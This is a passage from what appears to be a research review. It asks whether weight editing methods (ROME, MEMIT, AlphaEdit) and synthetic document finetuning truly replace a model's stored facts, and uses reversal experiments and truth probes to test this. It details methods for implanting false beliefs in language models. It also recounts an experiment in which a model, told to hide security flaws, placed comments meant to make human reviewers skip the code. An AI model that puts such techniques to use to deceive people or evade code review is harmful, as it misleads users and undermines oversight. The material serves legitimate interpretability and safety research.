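| MEMIT | Llama 3.2 | 8.8% | 87% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 | 7.9% | 88% | 70% | 60% |

An edit counts as reversed if the masked model gives the old object a higher probability than the new one. Without the mask, the edited models did so in at most 7.2% of cases, and usually in under 2%.

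The held-out results are good evidence that the old facts are still stored. The mask is the same for every edit, so it can't store the link between Curie and radium. If the model returns to "radium" for a subject that wasn't used to train the mask, the information must come from the remaining weights. However, the held-out edits involve the same ten relations as the training data, so the mask might have learned something about those relations. Holmov and colleagues therefore tested the ROME masks on 1,000 edits from ten other relations. The masks still reversed 77% of the edits in GPT-2 XL, but only 59% in Llama 3.2, so part of the effect in Llama seems to depend on the type of fact.

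A model can also prefer the old object to the new one without recalling it. Disabling the edit might make "krypton" improbable without making "radium" likely. The last column of the table addresses this only by comparing the masked model with the original, which may never have ranked the true object first. Before editing, GPT-2 XL gave the old objects an average probability of 4.5%, and Llama 3.2 gave them 0.0025%. Even after editing, Llama gave the new objects only about 0.02%, so at least as measured, its reversals mostly changed which of two very unlikely words was more probable.

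Holmov and colleagues tested whether edits need the weights that the mask removes by keeping the mask in place while ROME computed its edits. The success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that these weights are necessary, though more than a third of the edits succeeded without them. A random mask of the same size would be a useful comparison, since removing any weights from the matrix might interfere with an edit.

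#### How the edit overrides the old answer

Holmov and colleagues then examined how the edited models produce the new answer. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to intermediate vectors, to measure how much each attention and MLP block adds to a word's score. In GPT-2 XL, the edited MLP block added 4.55 to the new object's score, about 35 times what it had added to the old object's score before the edit. Attention blocks in later layers then added much more than usual. In Llama 3.2, the increase at the edited layer was modest, but attention added much more in layers 19 to 21. Contributions from the later MLP blocks followed broadly similar patterns for old and new facts. With the mask in place, the extra contribution from attention disappeared.

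They call this "overattention" and argue that the edit works by outweighing the old fact. The measurements fit that explanation, but they don't establish that the model attends more strongly to "Curie", as the term suggests. They capture how much the attention blocks add to a word's score, which could also rise if the model attended as before to a vector that now favours "krypton" much more strongly.

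The size of that push may depend partly on the learning rate used for the edit. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, found that nearly all methods of this family use a high learning rate, 0.5, when they search for the new vector. The resulting vectors are far longer than those the model normally produces, even after a step meant to limit their length. With a learning rate of 0.01, MEMIT's vectors returned to the normal range, and the edited model also gave the new object less often where it didn't belong. The overattention may therefore be a by-product of overly large edits. Testing the shared mask on smaller edits would show whether they too leave the old fact recoverable.

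### Prompts that bring the old answer back

An edited model can return to the old answer without further changes to its weights. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) give the example of a Llama 3 8B model edited with ROME to name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as president of the United States. The model answered "Donald Trump" to the plain prompt but went back to "Joe Biden" when the prompt began by asking whether Joe Biden was the president. The researchers call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to ordinary prompts but the old one after such a prefix.

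They tried three kinds of prefix: a question like the one about Biden, a repetition of the old answer, and a summary of the old answer's Wikipedia article. With the Wikipedia summaries, the Llama model gave the old answer in 55% of cases after ROME edits, 53% after MEMIT edits and 73% after AlphaEdit edits. With questions, the rates were between 35% and 38%. These figures overstate how common the problem is, because Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases where an edited model had proved vulnerable. The figures are more useful for comparing editing methods.

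They used activation patching to find out where the old answer comes from. They ran each edited model once on the plain prompt and once with the prefix, then copied single hidden states from the second run into the first. Copying the state at the subject's last token in an early layer lowered the probability of the new answer, but it remained more probable than the old one. Copying the state at the final token in a later layer made the old answer more probable than the new one.

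Logit lens results suggested the same division of labour. In roughly layers 5 to 15, the prefix weakened the new answer, "krypton", at the subject's position, but the old answer, "radium", still ranked below it. The early hidden states therefore seem to suppress the new answer without promoting the old one. Certain attention blocks later raise the probability of the old answer at the final token. When Xie and colleagues set the output of these blocks to zero, the old answer no longer overtook the new one.

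They then looked at attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention block. In the Llama model edited with ROME, they switched off the heads whose outputs most clearly pointed to the old answer. The old answer's probability after a prefix fell from 57% to 36%, while the new answer's rose only from 16% to 21%. The effect on the old answer was similar in size for MEMIT, and in Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. They traced part of this effect to particular directions in the heads' output matrices. For one head, the most influential 5% of these directions yielded the old answer among the top five words in 63% of cases, and the new answer in only 2%. Removing the most influential 10% of directions from the prominent heads lowered the old answer's probability from 61% to 49%.

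Xie and colleagues conclude that these heads contain the original knowledge. But all three kinds of prefix mention the old answer, which could more simply explain at least some of the effect. Attention is good at copying words from earlier in the text, so a head that raises "radium" after a question about radium may have copied the word from the question. A useful control would be to ask the krypton model whether Marie Curie discovered helium. If it said "helium" as readily as it says "radium" after the matching question, the prefix would explain the result and we would learn nothing about what the weights store. How much more readily it says "radium" than "helium" would be a better measure of the old fact's influence.

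### Undoing an edit from the weights alone

The shared mask and the prefixes both rely on the old answers, the mask during training and the prefixes in the prompt. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reversed edits without the old answers. They wanted a defence against people who edit open models to spread misinformation, who are unlikely to publish the original weights or a list of their edits.

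Youssef and colleagues used the singular value decomposition, which rewrites any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices ordered by size. A ROME edit is a rank-one matrix, and usually a large one, so it should appear among the largest components. In GPT-2 XL, the largest component pointed in almost the same direction as the edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction. In Llama 3 8B, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several components. The researchers removed only the largest components, up to 15 of them.

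They tested this on 310 single ROME edits covering 31 relations. In the best setting for each model, the next word matched the original model's in about 94% of cases for GPT-2 XL, 80% for GPT-J, 80% for Llama 3 8B and 63% for Qwen2.5 7B. The procedure involves no training and has no access to the old answers, so it can't have put them back. The edit seems to be a large addition to a matrix that otherwise works much as before. Recovery also seems harder in some models. Qwen2.5 had the lowest rate both here and on held-out ROME edits in the shared-mask study. Architecture may explain this, since *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* places recall in most Qwen models in early attention blocks, which ROME doesn't edit.

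Matching the original model's behavior is slightly different from recovering a fact. Given "National Highway 45 is located in the country of", the original GPT-2 XL continued with "Georgia, in the state", and the repaired model with "Mexico, in the state". Given "Last Comic Standing was released on", both continued with "DVD in the US on". Such examples show that the repaired model behaves roughly as it did before the edit, but they can't show that it has recovered a fact, since the original model's output didn't contain one either.

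Reversal is less complete when a model contains many edits. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, made 100 edits to each model and tried to reverse 50 while keeping the other 50. They learned which entries within the largest components to shrink to reverse the selected edits. On CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, agreement with the original model on the selected facts rose from 28% to 76% for ROME, from 21% to 59% for MEMIT and from 26% to 50% for AlphaEdit. The method also disturbed many of the edits it was supposed to keep. Only 57% of the AlphaEdit edits in that group still produced the same next word as in the edited model.

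AlphaEdit does not necessarily erase more than ROME does. It spreads its change over several layers, which may make the change harder to separate from the rest of the matrix, and on GPT-2 XL the same method raised agreement for AlphaEdit to 84%. Xie and colleagues also found that, with Wikipedia summaries, the old answer came back more often after AlphaEdit edits than after ROME edits. Failure to reverse an edit is weak evidence of erasure unless several different methods fail.

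Youssef and colleagues could also identify the new object an edit had inserted. They trained one layer of the model to name it from only the edited matrix and a fixed, meaningless input. This worked for 91% to 99% of ROME edits, depending on the model, and nearly as well for relations absent from the training data. Weight edits also leave clear traces in the model's computation. Earlier detectors used hidden states or output probabilities to decide whether a given fact had been edited.

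### Negations and consequences

If an edit had really replaced a model's belief about Curie, the model should handle the new claim as it handles other facts. It should deny that she discovered radium, give 36 as the atomic number of the element she discovered, and still give Warsaw as her birthplace. Weight edits often fail such tests, and the way ROME works suggests why. Attention in these models covers only the current and earlier tokens, so in a given context the hidden state at "Curie" is the same whether the next words are "discovered", "did not discover" or "was born in". ROME therefore inserts the same vector pointing to krypton in all three cases. Only later computation can account for the rest of the sentence, and the search for v\* includes little to encourage this.

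Ye and colleagues measured how edits affect a subject's other attributes. When asked about a relation the edit hadn't touched, models edited with MEMIT preferred the inserted object to the correct answer in 70% to 75% of cases, compared with 51% to 67% for ROME and 2% to 6% for unedited models. In the running example, the edited model might favour "krypton" over "Warsaw" as Curie's birthplace. It seems to have acquired a strong association between the name and the word more than a new belief about chemistry.

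Negation exposes the same weakness. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (October 2025) reports that leading editing methods fail even on simple negated questions, and argues that they succeed on standard tests by exploiting shortcuts. Editing may not cause all of this failure, because Marks and Tegmark found that unedited models also give high probabilities to false negated statements. Comparing negated questions about edited facts with negated questions about unedited facts would help show how much of the failure comes from editing.

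In 2023, Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-J repeated most of its ROME edits but seldom applied them in chained questions, whose answers depend on the edited fact. Holmov and colleagues attribute such failures to suppression, arguing that related answers have no reason to change if the original knowledge is still in place. More recent results complicate this explanation. In October 2026, Ye and colleagues put chained questions to edited chat models as ordinary conversation rather than as sentences to complete. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for agreement with the edit. Qwen3.5 9B averaged 65.8 after ROME edits and 60.8 after MEMIT edits, compared with 6.4 without any edit. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 55.0 after ROME edits and 52.0 after MEMIT edits. Qwen's scores after ROME edits were sharply divided, with 57% of answers receiving the highest score and 24% the lowest.

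The explanation is probably that the models write out intermediate steps before answering. Of the correct answers from the Qwen model edited with ROME, 81% worked through the question step by step. Such a model would first write that Curie discovered krypton, and could then recall krypton's atomic number as usual. The second step uses the word "krypton" already in the text and requires no change to what the weights store about Curie. A minority of answers gave the final result directly, which is harder to explain this way.

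Whether a model gets the consequences of the new fact right is therefore a poor test of whether the edit erased the old one. A model could pass by reasoning from its own words while radium remained in the weights. It could also fail after complete erasure, if the new association were available only at the exact place where the edit inserted it.

### Does the edited model still represent the old fact as true?

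The reversal experiments are good evidence that ROME and MEMIT usually leave the old fact stored, at least in models with up to 8 billion parameters. They are weaker evidence about what the edited model represents while it answers "krypton". The shared mask and the removal of large components both change the model, and it prefers "radium" only after that change. The old association may be inactive until then. The reversal rates would be the same whether the edited model never used the old association or used it but had a stronger signal for "krypton".

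Holmov and colleagues' analysis of the separate blocks comes closer, because it examines edited models before any reversal. If later MLP blocks still add to the score of "radium" on the plain prompt, the old fact is decodable while the model processes that prompt, not merely stored. But a decodable word doesn't show that the model represents the claim as true. Xie and colleagues' readings have the same limitation, and they also come from prompts that mention the old answer. Neither group used a truth probe, though Slocum and colleagues ran belief tests on models edited with AlphaEdit as a comparison for SDF.

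It's hard to predict what a truth probe would find after a ROME edit. To judge the sentence "Marie Curie discovered radium", the probe reads the hidden state at the end, which draws on the altered state at "Curie". ROME optimized that altered state to make the model predict "krypton", without regard to how the model represents whether a finished sentence is true. The edit might leave that representation unchanged, and the probe would still label the sentence true. Or the conflict between "radium" and a strong signal for krypton might be enough to make the model represent the sentence as false, as it does with "Paris is in Japan".

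Probing three statements would help to separate these outcomes: that Curie discovered radium (the old fact), krypton (the edited one), and helium (a false control). If the edit displaced the old fact, radium should score about as low as helium, and krypton well above both. If the edit changed only the output, radium should still score like other true statements, and krypton like helium. If radium and krypton both scored high, the probe might be responding to association, since both words would be strongly linked to Curie's name after the edit. The probe should be trained on unrelated facts, because it could otherwise rely on the easily detected traces that weight edits leave.

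## Do models trained on false documents come to represent the falsehood as true?

ROME ties one name to one word, and the edited model often fails to adjust its other answers to match. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) is closer to how the model originally learned its facts, because its training texts mention the false claim in many settings and give reasons for it. If any of these methods can replace an old fact instead of only suppressing it, SDF seems the most likely candidate.

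One false claim that researchers have implanted through training documents is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (232°C). Recipes usually call for 350°F (177°C).

### How SDF works

*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method from earlier research on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known trait. The pipeline starts with a description of a false world, in which bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, use frozen butter and add a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. A language model picks out the key facts and lists types of document that might mention each one, such as textbooks or news articles. It then turns each type into more specific ideas, writes several documents for each idea, and revises every draft.

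Wang and colleagues first reported that revising the draft documents greatly strengthened the implanted claims. In June 2025 they added that a bug was partly responsible for this effect. The model writing the drafts hadn't received the description of the false world, so some drafts contradicted it. With the bug fixed, revision helped only modestly.

Slocum and colleagues train a chatbot on 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages, the model tends to bring up the claim in answers to unrelated questions. To reduce this further, they put a short tag at the start of every synthetic document but don't train the model to predict the tag. If the documents are about cake, for example, the model can learn what they say about it, but also learn that cake is the likely subject only when the tag is present.

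They trained with LoRA and normally added matrices of rank 64. Rank-one matrices, the kind of change that ROME makes, also implanted claims strongly after ten passes through the documents. SDF therefore doesn't need a more complex change to each matrix than ROME does, although LoRA usually changes many matrices and ROME changes only one.

### Four kinds of claim and three methods

Slocum and colleagues wanted to measure belief depth, the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary training. They looked at whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether the claim survives challenges, and whether the hidden states for it resemble those for true statements. They tested 24 claims, which they sorted by how plausible the model was likely to find them beforehand:

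| Class | Claims | Example | What the model had already learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the training data ends | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days | Nothing about the event |
| Earlier events | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion rights in August 2022 | Reports that voters rejected it |
| Subtle falsehoods | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Technical knowledge that conflicts with the claim |
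| Egregious falsehoods | 9 | Professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F | Basic knowledge that conflicts with the claim |

The researchers implanted each claim into Llama 3.3 70B in three ways, using SDF, prompting and AlphaEdit. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged and puts the claim in a system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, wrote 20 system prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the most effective one. AlphaEdit changes the weights while protecting a sample of other facts. For this method, Claude broke the description of the false world into single-sentence edits, such as changing the optimal temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F.

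AlphaEdit was not designed for claims this complex. The model couldn't connect short edits to the others, and the extra words in long edits distorted the vector that AlphaEdit uses as a key. Adding more rewordings of each edit didn't reliably help. AlphaEdit's poor results therefore show that it is bad at implanting a whole story, but they are weaker evidence about a single substitution such as krypton for radium.

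### Does the model use the claim?

A model that has adopted the false claim about cakes should apply it in related tasks as well as answer "450°F" when asked for the temperature. To test this, Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven and a web page with a recipe. They also asked it about temperature-related safety rules in commercial bakeries and for a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how long ovens last at a given temperature. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers excluded answers too ambiguous to judge.

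SDF models and prompted models usually applied the implanted claims in all three kinds of test, though they did so less often in the practical tasks when the claims were egregious. AlphaEdit models mostly didn't apply the claims. SDF models also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the training documents were in English.

The variety of the documents mattered more than their number on these indirect tests. When Slocum and colleagues trained models on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description, the models answered direct questions about as well as after ordinary SDF, but applied the claim much less often in other contexts. Repetition seems to be enough to teach a model an answer, but the model needs training on the claim in many different contexts before it will apply the claim in new ones.

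A model may also act on a claim that it rejects when questioned about it. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents saying that human reviewers always skip code below a comment such as "ignore the below code". When instructed to hide security flaws in users' code, the model sometimes placed such comments above the flaws. But when given descriptions of the true and false worlds and asked which was right, it almost always chose the true one. Stating the claim in the system prompt, without the training, also led the model to use it. Acting on a claim is therefore weak evidence that a model represents it as true.

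### Does the claim survive a challenge?

Slocum and colleagues next challenged the models in three ways. They warned a model that its recent training had included something false and told it to answer from common sense and first principles. They asked it to find the errors in a text that endorsed the claim. They also had Claude argue against the claim for four turns, pointing out contradictions. SDF claims mostly survived, apart from some of the egregious ones, while claims given in a prompt often did not.

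In the Kansas example, the SDF model still answered after the warning that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, and it used the false description's invented name, "Value the Unborn". The prompted model answered that voters had defeated the amendment and gave its real name, "Value Them Both". The AlphaEdit model also gave the true result, so the old fact was still stored after both prompting and the weight edit. The SDF model's answer could mean that training either erased the old fact or displaced it.

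The cake claim is one of the egregious claims, which held up worst. When Slocum and colleagues asked SDF models to criticise their own answers, the models abandoned many of these claims. In some cases they found the errors more readily when told that another model had written the answer. When models had to choose between full descriptions of the true and false worlds, neither SDF nor prompting was good at getting them to choose the false one if the claim was egregious. The model trained to treat gravity as an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* concludes more generally that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies instead of crisp beliefs that researchers can easily check.

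The model's earlier knowledge helps predict which claims will survive. Before training the model on false documents, Slocum and colleagues measured how much probability it gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. This probability accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between claims on most of their measures. The model's own ratings of a claim's plausibility were a weaker predictor.

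SDF models often gave up the implanted claim when a simulated web search returned the true description. But this is a poor test of whether the old fact survives, because the original model, which had no such training, changed its answers about as readily when the search returned the false description. The models seem to follow detailed documents in their context, whether those documents are true or false.

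Longer reasoning did little to weaken the implanted claims, even when the model was told to look for contradictions. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims, including the one about cakes, into Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason at length before answering. They varied the length of its reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens, beyond which it mostly repeated itself. The model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. The researchers suggest that current training gives models little incentive to question their own factual beliefs, though that may change.

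In one of these transcripts, the model describes 350°F as common advice but concludes that 450°F is best. Training seems to have displaced the old answer without erasing it, since the model can still produce it. However, the training documents could also have taught the model to contrast professional practice with common advice, in which case its mention of 350°F would be weak evidence about what it stored before.

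### What standard truth probes find

A model could learn to defend a claim in conversation while still representing it as false. To test for this, Wang and colleagues fitted a difference-of-means probe to a middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 200 pairs of correct and incorrect Spanish translations. The probe averaged 95% accuracy on statements about cities and number comparisons. When they applied it to the SDF models, it classified many implanted claims as true and many of the contradicted facts as false.

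Slocum and colleagues ran a similar test on all three methods, using logistic regression probes on layer 35 of Llama 3.3 70B. They trained the probes on 200 true and false answers to multiple-choice questions based on DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. Each question described something, such as a Colombian airline, and asked which of two categories it belonged to. They fitted the probes to the edited models, which avoids the problem of an edit shifting all the hidden states past the threshold of a probe fitted before the edit.

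To test the cake claim, Slocum and colleagues would give the model a question with 350°F and 450°F as options, followed by each answer in turn, and apply the probe to the hidden state at the final token. They counted the claim as implanted only if the probe labelled "450°F" true and "350°F" false. They used 40 such questions for each claim and reported the share on which the probe reversed the truth. For both SDF and prompting, this share was high for most claims except the most egregious. They interpret frequent probe errors as a sign that the model genuinely believes the implanted claim.

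They report that AlphaEdit performed poorly across their evaluations. This partly answers what a truth probe would find after a weight edit, but the same low score could result from two different outcomes. The probe could still label the old fact true and the new claim false, as one would expect from suppression, or it could label both true. Separate rates for the two statements would distinguish these cases.

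#### Why prompted claims also pass

The probe labels the prompt's claim true in the prompted model, even though the weights haven't changed and the model often returns to the truth when challenged. This is probably because a model's hidden states depend on the whole text as well as on its weights. If the prompt contains a persuasive argument for 450°F, attention can carry that information to the final token, where it influences both the answer and the probe's output. The probe's output then reflects what the model treats as true in this conversation, which may differ from what it would treat as true without the prompt.

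Challenging a model changes the conversation, which also changes the model's hidden states. Slocum and colleagues repeated the probe test after warning the models about false training. Truth scores fell more for the prompted claims than for the SDF claims, which fits this explanation.

The probe might also be tracking which answer the model is likely to give. In most of the DBpedia questions, that is presumably also the right answer, so the training data can't separate the two. Mallen and colleagues separated truth from the model's likely answer by training probes on Alice's correct answers and testing them on Bob's wrong ones. Without a similar check, a standard probe that labels 450°F true is weak evidence of displacement. The evidence is stronger for SDF than for prompting, mainly because most SDF claims also survive the challenges.

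Probe results can also change for reasons unrelated to the implanted claim. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that SDF on a 3-billion-parameter model also changed probe measurements of unrelated beliefs, which should have stayed the same. Researchers therefore need to probe unrelated facts before and after training.

### What adversarial probes find

A standard probe could classify an implanted claim as true even if the claim differs from genuine facts along some other direction in the hidden states. Researchers can look for such a direction by including implanted falsehoods in the probe's training data and labeling them false. Slocum and colleagues call this adversarial probing.

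They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims together into Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model chosen to save computing time, and added 20 topics with no implanted claims. They then trained linear probes on layer 15 using 59 of the 60 topics and tested them on the remaining one. For example, a probe tested on the 450°F cake claim would have trained on other implanted falsehoods, such as a third main island in New Zealand, but not on any statements about cakes. If it labelled the cake claim false, the implanted falsehoods must share something that distinguishes them from true statements.

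The 20 true claims serve as a control. Slocum and colleagues implanted them with the same pipeline, so a probe that merely detected synthetic training would wrongly label them false.

The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, including prompted claims that had passed the standard test. They missed all the SDF claims about events after the training data ends, and identified two of the five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues conclude that the claims the probes missed are "linearly indiscriminable" from genuine knowledge.

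The model had no old facts about the later events, so the claims about them can't show that SDF displaces old facts. It's also unclear whether at least one of these claims was false. The published summary of a claim about attacks on Minnesota legislators on 14 June 2025 describes a real event, though the training documents may have changed the details. The three claims about earlier events are the study's best evidence that SDF can displace an old fact, because the model's original training data contradicted them, but they are only three claims in a small model. In behavioural tests on models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, implanted claims were as strong or stronger in larger models, but these tests didn't include adversarial probes.

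A failed search also doesn't prove that no distinguishing direction exists. The probe learned from only 19 or 20 implanted falsehoods, at one layer, and may have missed a direction that a probe with more data would find. But the experiment may also have made detection easier than usual. To save computing time, Slocum and colleagues left out the web pages they normally mix in. In other tests, these pages made the implanted subject less prominent in the model's hidden states, even when the model was processing unrelated text.

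### Why distinguishable doesn't mean disbelieved

Slocum and colleagues argue that an adversarial probe labeling 450°F false doesn't show that the model knew the truth all along. The model's hidden states might carry traces of how it learned a claim, and a probe could use these traces even if the model represented the claim as true. Similarly, someone who read in a tabloid that a politician had resigned may remember where the story came from without doubting it.

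They checked for such traces by removing the 20 true implanted claims from the probe's training data, so that signs of synthetic training would help it identify false claims. The probe then did better on the claims about earlier events, although it still mostly classified two of them as true. SDF therefore leaves traces that a probe can detect. It is unclear whether including the true claims had been enough to stop the original adversarial probe from using these traces.

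Slocum and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what that probe relied on. A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that learns to rebuild hidden states from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few for each state. Many of the directions respond to a recognisable kind of text, so researchers can describe them in words. Slocum and colleagues trained a difference-of-means probe on all 60 topics, measured how closely each dictionary direction aligned with it, and examined the 20 closest.

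Some of the results were unsurprising. Directions that responded to conspiracy theories and false geography pointed towards "false", as did one that responded to physically impossible "what if" questions, such as how long a snail would take to travel around the Moon. A direction that responded to words for normal or typical things pointed towards "true", as did one that responded to cautious or traditional choices.

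The direction for hypotheticals suggests that the model may represent some implanted claims as premises to reason from without accepting them. It could then calculate an oven's running costs at 450°F much as it would answer a question about an imaginary planet. Representing the claims this way would count against displacement. The directions for normalness can be explained less interestingly by the wording of the synthetic documents, which use words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do and often present the implanted claim as unexpected but true. A probe could therefore identify some falsehoods because the documents had described them as surprising. When asked whether they held any surprising beliefs, SDF models also often mentioned the implanted claim.

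The control with true claims may not fully rule this out, because documents about true claims may express less surprise. The analysis also doesn't show which directions the probe depends on most for its accuracy. The researchers ranked the dictionary directions by how closely they aligned with the probe, and labelled them by reading examples.

A causal test would be more informative. If pushing the hidden states along the adversarial probe's direction made the model answer 350°F again, the model would probably be using the information the probe found. Wang and colleagues propose another demanding test: finetuning the model itself to distinguish implanted falsehoods from true beliefs. If it learned to identify falsehoods that were not in its training examples, it would have access to the distinction, although, like the probe, it might be relying on traces of SDF.

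### Documents marked as false

The direction for hypotheticals raises the possibility that SDF only teaches a model to pretend. Slocum and colleagues compared SDF models with a model without SDF training that was told to pretend the claim was true. The pretending model did well on direct questions, but it abandoned the claim much more often when told to scrutinise its reasoning and in scenarios where a wrong answer would cause harm. In these scenarios, SDF models were more likely to keep to the subtle claims and those about earlier events, so their behaviour differed from ordinary pretending.

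They then tried to make the documents less convincing. One version began with a notice that the document was synthetic and that someone had inserted it to make models believe something false. Another summarised the false world and pointed out which parts were untrue. These warnings made training less effective only for egregious claims, such as the cake advice. For more plausible claims, training worked about as well as before, even though the model could recognise the documents as untrustworthy when asked. The apparent credibility of the people and institutions named in the documents also made little difference. Training a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a description of SDF before implanting the claims did not help it resist them.

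One change did prevent the claims from taking hold. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations instead of documents, with a system prompt that described the false world, labeled it false, and instructed the model to pretend it was true. When they removed the prompt for testing, the model no longer gave the false answers in any of the four classes. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers.

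A simpler explanation, though unlikely to be the whole one, is that the model could produce the right replies during training by copying from the system prompt, so training did little to store the claim in its weights. Slocum and colleagues also put a summary of the false world and an instruction to pretend at the top of ordinary synthetic documents. The model could have copied from that summary too, but this version fully blocked only the egregious claims.

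## What decides how fully a trained falsehood displaces the old fact?

Slocum and colleagues found that a notice calling a document false made training less effective only for egregious claims. A May 2026 experiment on "negation neglect" used much heavier warnings, and models still adopted even egregious claims.

### Training on denials

The researchers invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. They generated documents that treated each claim as true, and added several sentences at the start and end saying the story was fabricated. They trained a separate copy of a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters on each claim and asked each copy 50 questions, including some meant to catch a model that merely repeats its training text.

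| Condition | Answers treating the claim as true |
|---|---|
| No training on the claim | 2.5% |
| Documents with warnings, placed in the prompt | 15.3% |
| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Training on the same documents without warnings | 92.4% |

The model could understand the warnings, since it mostly rejected the claims when the documents were in its prompt. After training on the same documents, it mostly accepted them. Belief was about as high when warnings surrounded every sentence that mentioned the claim. In a smaller Qwen3.5 model, belief also rose from 12% to over 97% after training on documents that described the claim as fictional or gave it a 3% chance of being true.

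Putting the denial inside the sentence did help. When the documents used wording like "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", belief was 0% for one of the two claims tested and 7% for the other, which was about an invented man who supposedly worked as a dentist. The model's open-ended answers contradicted the dentist claim, but it still wrote "dentist" when filling in gaps, so it seems to have associated the word with his name without representing the claim as true. Separate warnings probably worked less well because they leave the bare false sentence in the documents, and training rewards the model for predicting it.

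Stating the old fact in the warnings, such as that Noah Lyles had won the race, also reduced belief in the false claims. Belief then averaged 39.9% and was highest for the more plausible claims. One of the researchers recalled an informal run in which half the documents asserted the claim and half denied it in the same sentence that stated it. In that run, belief in the more egregious claims ended near zero.

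### Can a model fit the documents and reject the claim?

The researchers attribute negation neglect to an inductive bias, a tendency of training to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. To test this, they trained a model on documents about a supposed eruption of Mount Vesuvius in 2015, with warnings throughout. They mixed in 150 questions about the eruption, with answers from the original model that denied it or didn't mention it. The model learned to deny the eruption in conversation, and its loss on new documents (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) fell from 2.00 to 1.12. Training without the 150 questions gave the same loss, so learning to deny the eruption didn't make the model worse at predicting the documents.

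The researchers then removed the questions and continued training on the documents. Belief in the eruption rose quickly, and the most plausible claims showed the largest rise. They conclude that a model can fit the documents while representing the claim as false, but that further training moves it away from this solution.

However, denials in conversation don't show that the model represented the claim as false. The 150 answers may only have taught it to suppress a claim it already represented as true, and removing them would then also have raised belief. Applying a truth probe before and after the removal would help to separate these explanations. The researchers also don't establish where the bias comes from. One suggestion is that models have seen few documents with such warnings in ordinary training and haven't learned how to treat them, but a small attempt to teach this gave mixed results.

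A model can treat a trained claim as fiction without any warning. One of the researchers trained Kimi K2.5, a large Chinese open model, on documents claiming that an earthquake destroyed San Francisco in 2023. In its reasoning, the model often recalled the earthquake and then dismissed it as the plot of the 2015 film *San Andreas*. He later suspected that the learning rate had been too low, so the result is weak, but it suggests that a model can attribute a trained claim to a similar story it already knows.

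### Putting the claim in the prompt

In another short run, the negation neglect researchers described the false claim in the user's message and trained the model to predict only the document that followed. The model didn't adopt the claim at all, presumably because it could copy the claim from the message.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used a similar setup. Ordinary SDF requires a new training run for each set of claims, and they wanted a single model that would accept any claim placed in a marked part of its prompt. They generated synthetic documents about many false facts, put each document's fact in the marked part, and trained the model to predict only the document. They then tested this method, which they call prompt-conditioned SDF, on facts the model had not seen in training.

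They counted a response as belief only if it acted on the fact without mentioning, even in its reasoning, that the fact came from the prompt. On simple questions, the belief rate of Qwen3 8B rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. Each fact came with 100 documents, so models trained on more facts also trained on more text, and these figures don't separate the effect of more facts from the effect of more text. When they kept the number of facts at 40 and varied the documents per fact, the rate was 21% with one document, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500.

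#### Why these beliefs give way

In a harder test, the user first asked whether the model was sure, then said that authoritative references clearly stated the opposite. The original model still asserted the false fact after both challenges in 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% for the prompt-conditioned model. Models trained with ordinary SDF on a single fact did so more often.

The likely explanation is that the prompt-conditioned model has learned generally to accept claims in the marked part, but its weights have never been trained on this particular falsehood, so they should still store the old fact. Once the user objects, one sentence supports the claim, while the objection and the model's stored knowledge count against it. An SDF model has the claim and thousands of supporting details in its weights, and the user's objection doesn't remove them. Sutradhar and Roger didn't test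 this explanation directly. Some models may also give in simply because users insist, so it would be useful to know how often the same models abandon true facts when users object.

Adding reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for using the fact without citing the prompt raised the figure from 47% to 55%. Sutradhar and Roger warn that this training may teach a model to hide its source without changing what it believes.

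They also measured the models' internal states with a Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that estimates how a middle layer's hidden state affects the final one before converting it into words. At each position, they counted how many of the ten highest-ranked words were ones like "false" or "mistaken". Just after the original model had read a false fact in the marked part, the average count was 0.53, compared with 0.007 for true facts. In the prompt-conditioned model, the averages were 0.013 for false facts and 0.010 for true ones.

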